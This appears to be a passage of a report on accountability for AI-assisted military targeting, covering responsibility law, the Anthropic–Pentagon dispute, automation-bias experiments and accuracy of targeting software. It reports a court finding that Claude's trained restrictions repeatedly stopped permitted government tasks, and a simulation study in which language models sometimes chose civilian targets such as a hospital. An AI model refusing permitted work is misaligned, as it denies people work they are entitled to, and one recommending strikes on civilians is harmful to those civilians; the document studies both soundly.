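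*Machine Failing* (2024) also works backwards from accidents, but looks for causes in how armed forces buy and develop software. Its four cases include the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot missile batteries that hit friendly forces in 2003, and the 2017 accident involving the destroyer USS John S. McCain. According to Lawfare, a confusing navigation interface led to the McCain accident, in which 10 sailors died. *Machine Failing* traces such accidents to design decisions made up to decades earlier, often by contractors who had heard little from the people who would use the software. This supports the view that developers and integrators have duties too. Those duties may be hard to enforce, however, because a developer may have retired long before anyone discovers that she neglected them.

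### Whether a shared duty is anyone's duty

Critics reply that nobody will feel responsible if everyone shares responsibility. Justice in Conflict warns that the involvement of engineers, planners, operators and AI trainers dilutes responsibility. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote *The Accountability Surface*, notes that involving people at more points can make it harder to work out who is responsible.

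A 1968 psychology experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané gives the worry some support. Students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Before the recording cut off, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear had reported it, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

If reviewers behave in the same way, adding one can mean that fewer flawed targets are caught. Suppose one attentive reviewer catches 80% of flawed targets. Two such reviewers, working independently, would catch 96%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only half, together they catch 75%. In this example, adding the second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 55%.

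Supporters can accept all of this and blame the way the duty is worded. The students in the experiment had no assigned task, and an order that "all personnel will ensure data quality" leaves officers in much the same position. If the order instead requires a particular captain to confirm the date of the latest image for every target, that captain cannot assume that somebody else will do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that divided responsibility can support effective checks if roles and powers to intervene are clear, but becomes a weakness if there are gaps between the roles.

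Duties can also overlap and still be specific. The captain must confirm the date of the image, and the operator must separately look up the building on a public map. If both fail, each is fully at fault, regardless of the other's failure, just as each officer with a launch key is fully responsible for turning it.

Critics expect that as an armed force makes more people responsible for a process, each person will check less, pass doubts along instead of acting on them, and blame someone else after a failure. Supporters expect this only where duties are general. Where duties are specific and people have the power to refuse, they expect people to report more doubts and investigators to find the neglected duty sooner. An armed force could test these predictions in exercises by planting outdated records among the targets, then comparing units that have a general duty to check with units whose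 members each have a specific one.

The Minab case gives some support to both sides. Repeated reviews left the entry unchanged, as critics would expect if each reviewer relied on the others. Supporters can point to the analyst's remarks, which seem to have gone no further because nobody had the specific duty to forward them.

Even a good division of duties may not satisfy the victims' families, who could hear eight people each explain one part of what happened. An Accountable Officer could be required to explain all of it, but she could not personally pay compensation or change a supplier's contract.

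## The view that states and suppliers should answer as institutions

People who want states and suppliers to answer as institutions are thinking of cases where each person's fault is small or impossible to prove. An organisation can still compensate a family, rewrite a supplier's contract and connect two databases, even if none of its members did anything seriously wrong. Before the Minab strike, an analyst had noticed changes at the site, and commercial images showed a playground. The US military as a whole had, or could easily have got, the information it needed to recognise that the site was a school, though perhaps no single officer had all of it.

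The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that an organisation can make decisions that do not match its members' judgements, and that blaming only the members may then leave no one answerable for part of the wrong. In an invented example, three reviewers consider a target, and each thinks an attack is right only if the site is military and the harm to civilians would be acceptable.

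| Reviewer | Is the site military? | Is the expected harm acceptable? | Should the attack go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If headquarters counts the votes on the first two questions separately and attacks whenever both get a majority in favour, it will attack this target even though two of the three reviewers think it should not. All three may have answered honestly and carefully, so the fault lies in the procedure. In a connected system, the first two questions often go to different teams, and it may be nobody's job to ask the third.

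The Pentagon places responsibility on individuals. An official told CNN that the people who operate an AI tool and their superiors, not the software, must make sure its use is lawful, according to Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. But the department itself has chosen how much risk to run. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, quoted in Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It seems unfair for an operator who trusts a hastily installed model to bear the results alone, since she did not choose that balance.

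Nobody can imprison an institution, so supporters of this view rely on compensation, public findings and changes of practice. They need to treat these as additions to the punishment of guilty individuals, because a state that could pay instead of holding a trial could use public money to protect the people who gave the order.

### State responsibility

International law can already hold a state to account without convicting anyone. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on how this works, in three main parts. Governments never turned the articles into a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as customary law.

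- Attribution: the conduct must count as the state's own. Armed forces are organs of the state, so whatever their members do in that capacity counts, even if they exceed their orders. A company's conduct counts if the law gives it governmental powers or if the state directs or controls what it does.
- Breach: the conduct must fall short of one of the state's international obligations.
- Reparation: the state must restore what it can, pay for damage that money can measure, and give satisfaction for the rest, for example by acknowledging the breach or apologising.

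A state can be responsible without intent, unless the rule it broke requires intent, as the rule against genocide does. To establish US responsibility for Minab, Iran would have to show that American forces fired the missiles and that they had not done everything feasible to check the target. It would not have to show which officer should have looked at a newer image, or what that officer was thinking. The United States could not avoid responsibility by blaming the Maven software, because its own officers chose to rely on it.

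State responsibility is still not automatic. The duty of precaution requires only what is feasible, so a state that checked properly and made a reasonable mistake may have broken no rule. In that case, its soldiers would have committed no crime and the state would owe nothing.

Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Invezz that AI makes both individual and state responsibility harder to apply. His reasons included unsettled law, the number of people involved and the difficulty of investigating opaque systems. The number of people seems a smaller obstacle to a claim against a state, because a claimant who can show that the failure occurred somewhere in the armed forces does not have to divide responsibility among officers. Opacity remains just as serious an obstacle, because the state usually holds the logs and may be the only party that can read them.

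These rules are weakly enforced. The claim usually belongs to the victims' government, not to the victims. The International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have consented, and states can withdraw from treaties that give this consent. In 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty Iran had used to bring several earlier cases. If a family sues a foreign state in the courts of the family's own country, that state is usually immune for what its forces did in war. Most payments therefore depend on diplomacy. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later $28 million for the building. It called the first payment voluntary and admitted no legal liability.

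### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the usual remedy is compensation. In 2016 Rebecca Crootof proposed a category of "war torts" with autonomous weapons in mind. A state would have to answer for such a weapon's serious violations of the law of armed conflict, even if nobody had intended them. She drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when modern tort law developed because older law dealt badly with injuries caused by machines. In 2022 she proposed that states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts of war.

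| Route | What a claimant or prosecutor must show | Who answers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | A person's unlawful act and guilty state of mind | That person | Punishment |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law attributable to the state | The state | Reparation |
| War tort, in the broader 2022 version | Civilian harm caused by the state's act of war | The state | Compensation |

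Under the broader version, the family of someone killed through a reasonable mistake would receive compensation without anyone having to call the attack a crime. This would fill the gap in accountability left by rare cases in which everyone took proper care and somebody still died.

The proposal might also change how armed forces behave. As an invented example, suppose 20 of a force's 1,000 strikes wrongly hit civilians, and better checks costing $30 million would halve the number of wrongful strikes. If the force owes $5 million in compensation for each wrongful strike, the checks save it $50 million, more than they cost. If it owes $2 million, they save only $20 million, and a force that cared only about its budget would not adopt them. Low payments could therefore leave incentives almost unchanged.

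Critics worry that a rich state might treat compensation as the price of permission to kill. The danger is real if payment rules out prosecution. But a force that pays nothing has even less financial reason to avoid killing, and Crootof means war torts to exist alongside criminal law, much as a violent driver can face both a prosecution and a lawsuit.

Other objections are harder to answer. A state that must pay for every civilian it harms has a reason to deny that it carried out the strike, or to count the dead as fighters. An enemy could increase what its opponent owes by hiding among civilians. In a city that both sides have shelled, a tribunal might be unable to tell whose shell destroyed a house. States would also have to agree to the arrangement, even though those that bomb most would pay most. The money would come from the treasury, so the headquarters that set the pace would be little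 affected unless the payment came out of its own budget.

### When one state strikes on another's intelligence

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State was making car bombs. The explosives stored inside blew up and wrecked the surrounding district. The Dutch government later put the death toll at about 70, including fighters. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and its Iraqi partners counted at least 85 civilians killed. The public did not learn that Dutch aircraft had carried out the attack until October 2019, when the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS reported it.

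A commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence and had known too little about the people living near the factory, who included families displaced by the war. A Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters could refuse a target, but that power was of little use if the officer's only information about the target came from the partner proposing it. The commission also criticised the defence ministry for giving parliament incorrect information. By then the government had set aside more than €4 million for projects in Hawija instead of compensating families individually.

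The Netherlands is legally responsible for the bombs its aircraft dropped, no matter who found the target. The responsibility of the partner that supplied the intelligence is less clear. Under the 2001 articles, a state that helps another to commit a wrongful act is responsible for helping only if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful. A state that passes on mistaken intelligence in good faith will seldom meet that condition, though it may have broken its own duty of precaution if its officers helped to plan the attack. Each ally can therefore blame the other, since the partner did not drop the bombs and the Netherlands did not supply the intelligence.

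AI can move an ally further from the evidence behind a strike, since the ally may receive a score from a partner's model without access to the classified data used to produce it. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a target proposed by a partner's model and must ask a legal officer whether the team is working to its own standard or the partner's. The article says that, in practice, Australians in a coalition work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. Yet Australia would answer for the strike. An ally in this position could make disclosure of the evidence's date and origin a condition of taking part. At Hawija, asking who lived near the factory would have helped more than checking the factory again.

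### Suppliers and the government contractor defence

A state that pays compensation for a strike may want to recover the money from the company whose software failed, and injured people may want to sue the company directly. In the United States, their main obstacle is the government contractor defence, established by the Supreme Court by five votes to four in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but the Supreme Court held that the maker is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met.

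- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The reasoning was that choosing a military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat performance, which the law leaves to the government. If contractors had to pay for those choices, they would raise their prices and the government would pay anyway. The duty to warn exists because a supplier might otherwise profit from keeping quiet.

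All three conditions suit a hatch better than an AI model. Nobody specifies the billions of numbers inside a model the way an engineer draws a hatch. The government can specify results, such as how often the model must recognise a truck, and leave the rest to training. A court would have to decide whether specifying results counts as "reasonably precise" approval of the design. Lower courts have held that a government rubber stamp is not enough, and the January strategy, according to Invezz, calls for the newest models to reach military systems within 30 days of public release.

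Conformity is hard to prove when versions change. If officials approve a model in March, the supplier replaces it in April and a strike goes wrong in May, evidence about the March version may prove very little. Warnings can also go out of date. Developers may learn of a new fault from civilian customers months after delivery, and their duty to report it depends on someone at the company knowing that the military still uses that version.

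The comparison needs one correction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Anthropic dispute, records that Claude does not change once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each replacement before it goes into operation. The defence is easier to apply to such a model than to one that keeps learning. Difficulties remain because models are replaced often and other companies may alter the thresholds and connections around them.

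The law can also shield states and suppliers from claims over mistaken attacks in combat. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and some of the victims' families sued both the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992. It reasoned that forces owe no duty of care to people they attack in combat, even by mistake, and that this protection extended to the manufacturers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without accepting liability, but the manufacturers did not pay.

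### The Anthropic dispute

The best-known conflict between a military and an AI supplier was about what the military could use the AI for, not about compensation. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

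In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require vendors generally to accept "any lawful use" of their models. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

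Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, but let the Pentagon phase it out. Hegseth announced that no one who did business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. In March he formally excluded the company from military supply chains under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the exclusion in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
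|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Blocked the measures before it for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the exclusion under the other statute, by two votes to one |

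The government first argues that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide with the courts what the armed forces may do, so a company that can forbid a lawful operation holds power over national defence for which nobody elected it. Hegseth called this a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an executive's question to another contractor about Claude's use in an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the appeal, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor on which a mission depends keeps control over lawful uses.

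Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had never objected to a particular operation. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch. After losing in the appeals court in September, Anthropic argued that the decision, if it stands, will expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

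In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that Michael had written "we are very close here" about a contract just after the government formally designated the company a security risk. The record showed that Anthropic could not alter, shut down or monitor a model that the Pentagon had installed.

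The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had ample grounds to fear that Claude would not perform as needed, because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years despite its advocacy and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this argument. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

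The two findings are compatible on the technology. A company with no access to an installed model cannot interfere in the middle of an operation, but the model may still decline a request because of its earlier training. How serious that is depends on how well testing reveals such refusals in advance. The government's lawyers stressed an example from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security.

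The statute before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers "any person" who may manipulate a system. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the appeals court majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own record pointed to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither lawsuit concerns what a supplier would owe the victims of a strike.

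### Who sets the limits when a supplier controls the model

Suppliers also influence military AI in ways less visible than a dispute over terms. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval. A supplier can shape most of the first five even when a person approves every strike.

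They describe five ways this can happen without any bad intent. A supplier can build its policies into the model, change the version, or threaten to withdraw it. It can know things about the model's behaviour that the user cannot see. Over the years, staff may come to expect whatever their usual model does well. In the Anthropic case the customer ended the relationship, but the months needed to remove Claude show how dependent the customer had become.

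Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable, so that the state could switch to another if a supplier left. Commercial models would produce analysis, and state-owned software would choose between them, apply the state's rules, keep the logs and send consequential decisions to a person.

The design is sensible but untested. Wei and Shu only argue for it, and they keep the inner workings of their own system secret. Replacing a model also means retesting every threshold that depended on the old one. State-owned software cannot remove a refusal trained into a model. It can only send the request to a different model, which may be worse at the task.

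Greater control would leave the state with fewer excuses. A state that chooses the version, holds the logs and approves the output can hardly blame a supplier for an outdated database entry, although the supplier would still answer for a fault it knew about and concealed. A supplier that warns that its model is unfit for a certain use, and is overruled, has met the third Boyle condition. But a company that ruled on exceptions by telephone during an operation, as Michael understood Anthropic to propose, would be taking part in the decision and would have to answer for each exception it granted or refused.

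## Can a person checking a machine catch its errors?

All four views of responsibility depend on someone in the chain noticing when the software is wrong. If an officer has no real chance of noticing, her approval protects nobody, and it is unfair to blame her for giving it. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

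Most of the worry is about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms. A person makes an error of omission if she fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission if she follows its wrong advice. A useful reviewer must also avoid the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

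### What a useful check requires

- Separate information: the reviewer needs evidence that did not come through the system she is checking, such as a new satellite image.
- Time: she needs long enough to look at that evidence, and to ask for more if it is unclear.
- Skill: she has to know how the system tends to fail and what a wrong output looks like.
- Authority to refuse: her "no" must stop the attack, or at least send the target to someone who can.
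- No penalty for refusing: if superiors judge her by how many targets she clears, she will learn to clear them.

Separate information also matters because software can leave out options. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with a process that narrows the choice before she knows there was one, so she cannot reconsider the options it removed.

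The Cove suggests procedures that would meet some of these conditions. A legal officer would ask whether evidence the team holds independently of the AI shows that the target is lawful. A second person would have to approve strikes above a set threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm. The article also reminds officers that they can say no, but this helps little if they have 90 seconds and can see only the AI's recommendation.

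### How much time each target gets

There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the average time available for each target is:

minutes per target = 1,440 × reviewers on duty ÷ targets per day

For the war with Iran, the table uses the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day and the average of roughly 340 a day over 38 days.

| Reviewers on duty | Minutes each at 1,000 targets a day | Minutes each at 340 targets a day |
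|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 21 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 85 |

"On duty" means working at any given moment, day or night, so a force with three shifts needs three times as many people. The figures also assume that reviewers take no breaks and do nothing else. If two people must check each target separately, the time available for each check halves. If a careful check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets a day require 21 reviewers on duty, or 63 over three shifts.

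The calculation is useful for planning, although it cannot show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. A headquarters that knows how long a proper check takes can work out how many targets its staff can check. A commander who orders more than that has decided that some will not be properly checked.

No realistic number of reviewers could read everything that planning software produces. In DASH-2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment, two suppliers' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. One person reading all 6,000 in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, a reviewer would see only the solutions the software ranked highest and would have to trust it about the rest.

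### What experiments have found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

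People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge corrects this. But many participants had good reason to change their answers, because they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing.

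In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

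The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets who were already right, received the same answer from the AI and kept it. Each cadet had five of the easier trials that the analysis used, and AI advice came in about four trials out of nine, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

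The result on wrong advice is more secure, and it suggests that selection or training can reduce automation bias. The cadets also took the adviser's quality into account, changing their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. The experiment cannot separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of the kind of student it admits. It also could not measure errors of omission, which may matter more in a connected system, where the usual sign of trouble is a missing warning.

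*Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online July 2026), comes closer to real targeting. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is one study with clear limits.

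This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI system recommends, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors. Someone who approves fewer AI-proposed strikes may be refusing good targets along with bad ones, and an explanation that makes people trust the software helps only if the software is right. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and none of them had to review two hundred targets in a shift.

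### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In the aircraft experiments the adviser was wrong about half the time. A system that was wrong so often would not stay in use for long, and people find errors harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for tools, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A review of automation research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite similarly found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

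Improving a machine can therefore lead its reviewer to catch a smaller share of its errors. The combination may still be safer, because there are far fewer errors to catch. If reviewers missed errors at the rates Wolfe found, they would miss 16 errors when a system got 100 of 1,000 targets wrong, and 3 when it got 10 wrong.

Rare errors also make good reviewers look obstructive. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a reviewer refuses 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She refuses 16 wrong targets and 98 right ones, so 86% of her refusals are mistakes. A superior who looks only at the refusals may tell her to stop wasting time, although she has prevented 16 wrongful attacks. A rule that protects reviewers who refuse targets therefore has to cover mistaken refusals too.

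Constant interruptions also make people worse at catching errors. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine often stopped with an unexplained error message, and its operators had to press P to continue. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) recounts that they restarted it dozens or even hundreds of times a day, so confirming had become meaningless by the time a real fault occurred. One operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. A targeting program that asks for confirmation at every step could likewise train its users to confirm without checking.

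### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriots had fired only 11 times in all, according to Breaking Defense. The crew that hit the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide whether it was an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Times article excerpted by the AI Incident Database.

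Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists the causes a Royal Air Force inquiry found for a Patriot battery firing on a friendly Tornado aircraft, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the lack of a signal identifying the Tornado as friendly. The Patriot crew could have refused to fire, but had little time and no independent information about what was approaching.

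John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that such a system becomes "de facto fully automated" if its crew is poorly trained. Breaking Defense (2017) also quotes him describing a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. People in that position do too little to stay practised but still have to take over in an emergency. Major General Michael Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", according to a related Breaking Defense article.

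Having crews trust the machine less can also lead to fatal errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's use of the Patriot, which relied more on the system, with the Navy's use of Aegis, which relied more on people. The USS Vincennes was using Aegis when its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Trusting the machine more would have saved them, because the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

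### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine and Local Call how Israel used its Lavender targeting system in Gaza. His reports drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the best-known claim was that staff approved each target in about 20 seconds. Lavender had reportedly marked up to 37,000 people.

One person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, the same work would take more than 1,500 shifts.

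The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems helped analysts and did not replace them, and dismissed the magazine's figures as "baseless in fact", according to The Cove. Kahn and colleagues, in the West Point study, also think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept, citing a later Washington Post investigation.

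+972 has not changed its position. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

Without the system's logs, outsiders cannot establish how long officers usually spent on each name. The accounts of six insiders make the claim serious, but they cannot show how common the practice was across a whole army. Calling Lavender a database does not rebut the claim, since an officer can approve a name from a database in 20 seconds.

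On either account, people senior to the reviewers made the important decision, either to allow 20 seconds or to set the confidence level that was good enough. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. An officer can doubt a recommendation and still approve it because she has been ordered to treat a certain score as sufficient. This may explain why Israeli personnel were wary of AI in an experiment while officers reportedly approved its suggestions quickly in war.

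Shereshevsky's theoretical work with Yuval Shany shows that better checking would not prevent all of the harm, because even a perfect reviewer would approve every lawful target an AI system found. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces used to leave many alone because they could not find or strike them all. People working without AI might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

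### How accurate the software is

The most often quoted accuracy figures for Maven are old. Air Force Times takes them from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures, and the models have changed several times since. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between overlooking a tank and mistaking a bus for one, which is an important difference.

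A machine's confidence scores can also mislead the person checking it. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting model was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. A reviewer who used that score to decide which targets to check would have skipped many that were wrong.

More recent figures concern planning, not recognition. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an Air Force general's statement that the AI in DASH-2 produced attack plans about 400 times faster than staff, but that some of the plans would not have worked. The Air Force judged the software to be as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of its recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%.

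In the next experiment, DASH-3, the best AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of their plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The comparison favors the software because it compares the best tools with typical human performance. Even so, the gap is large enough to make it hard to assume that a human planner should overrule the machine whenever they disagree. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Neither experiment tested whether a proposed target was a military one.

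### What language models recommend

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models would choose unlawful targets. Each simulation had six invented countries, all run by the same model, in a 14-turn air conflict. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, including talks, cyber operations and strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

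| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp, so any choice of one is alarming, but such choices were a small part of what the models did. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and random choices from the list would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. The models usually avoided civilian targets but not reliably, and reviewers find that pattern the hardest to police. The expected number of civilian casualties per dual-use or civilian strike also rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a reviewer who relaxed after checking a model's early advice would have missed the more harmful strikes.

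All three models are now well behind the newest ones, and none was adapted for military use. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on their list were strikes. No people took the same test, so the results cannot show whether officers would have done better. They do show that the choice of model affects how much a reviewer has to catch, and that testers need to study long exchanges as well as single answers.

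### What people do without the machine

In the best-known case of a person overruling a machine, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty on 26 September 1983 when warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov judged this to be a malfunction. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* cites the writer Paul Scharre's verdict that a human in the loop saved humanity.

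Petrov had most of what a useful check requires. He knew the new satellite system well enough to distrust it, expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and knew that ground radar had detected nothing. He also had minutes to think. But his superiors later reprimanded him over his paperwork, which gave other officers little encouragement to question a warning. The case shows that people can stop a disaster, but not how often they do.

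People who see no AI output also attack the wrong targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. The snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the platoon wounded two other Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

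Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions, but opposes letting it decide. In close combat, soldiers must judge what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos does not believe more data will teach software to tell the difference. This is a serious argument about what machines lack, but it is not evidence that people judge such scenes well. In Ramos's own case, a trained and experienced leader judged the situation badly.

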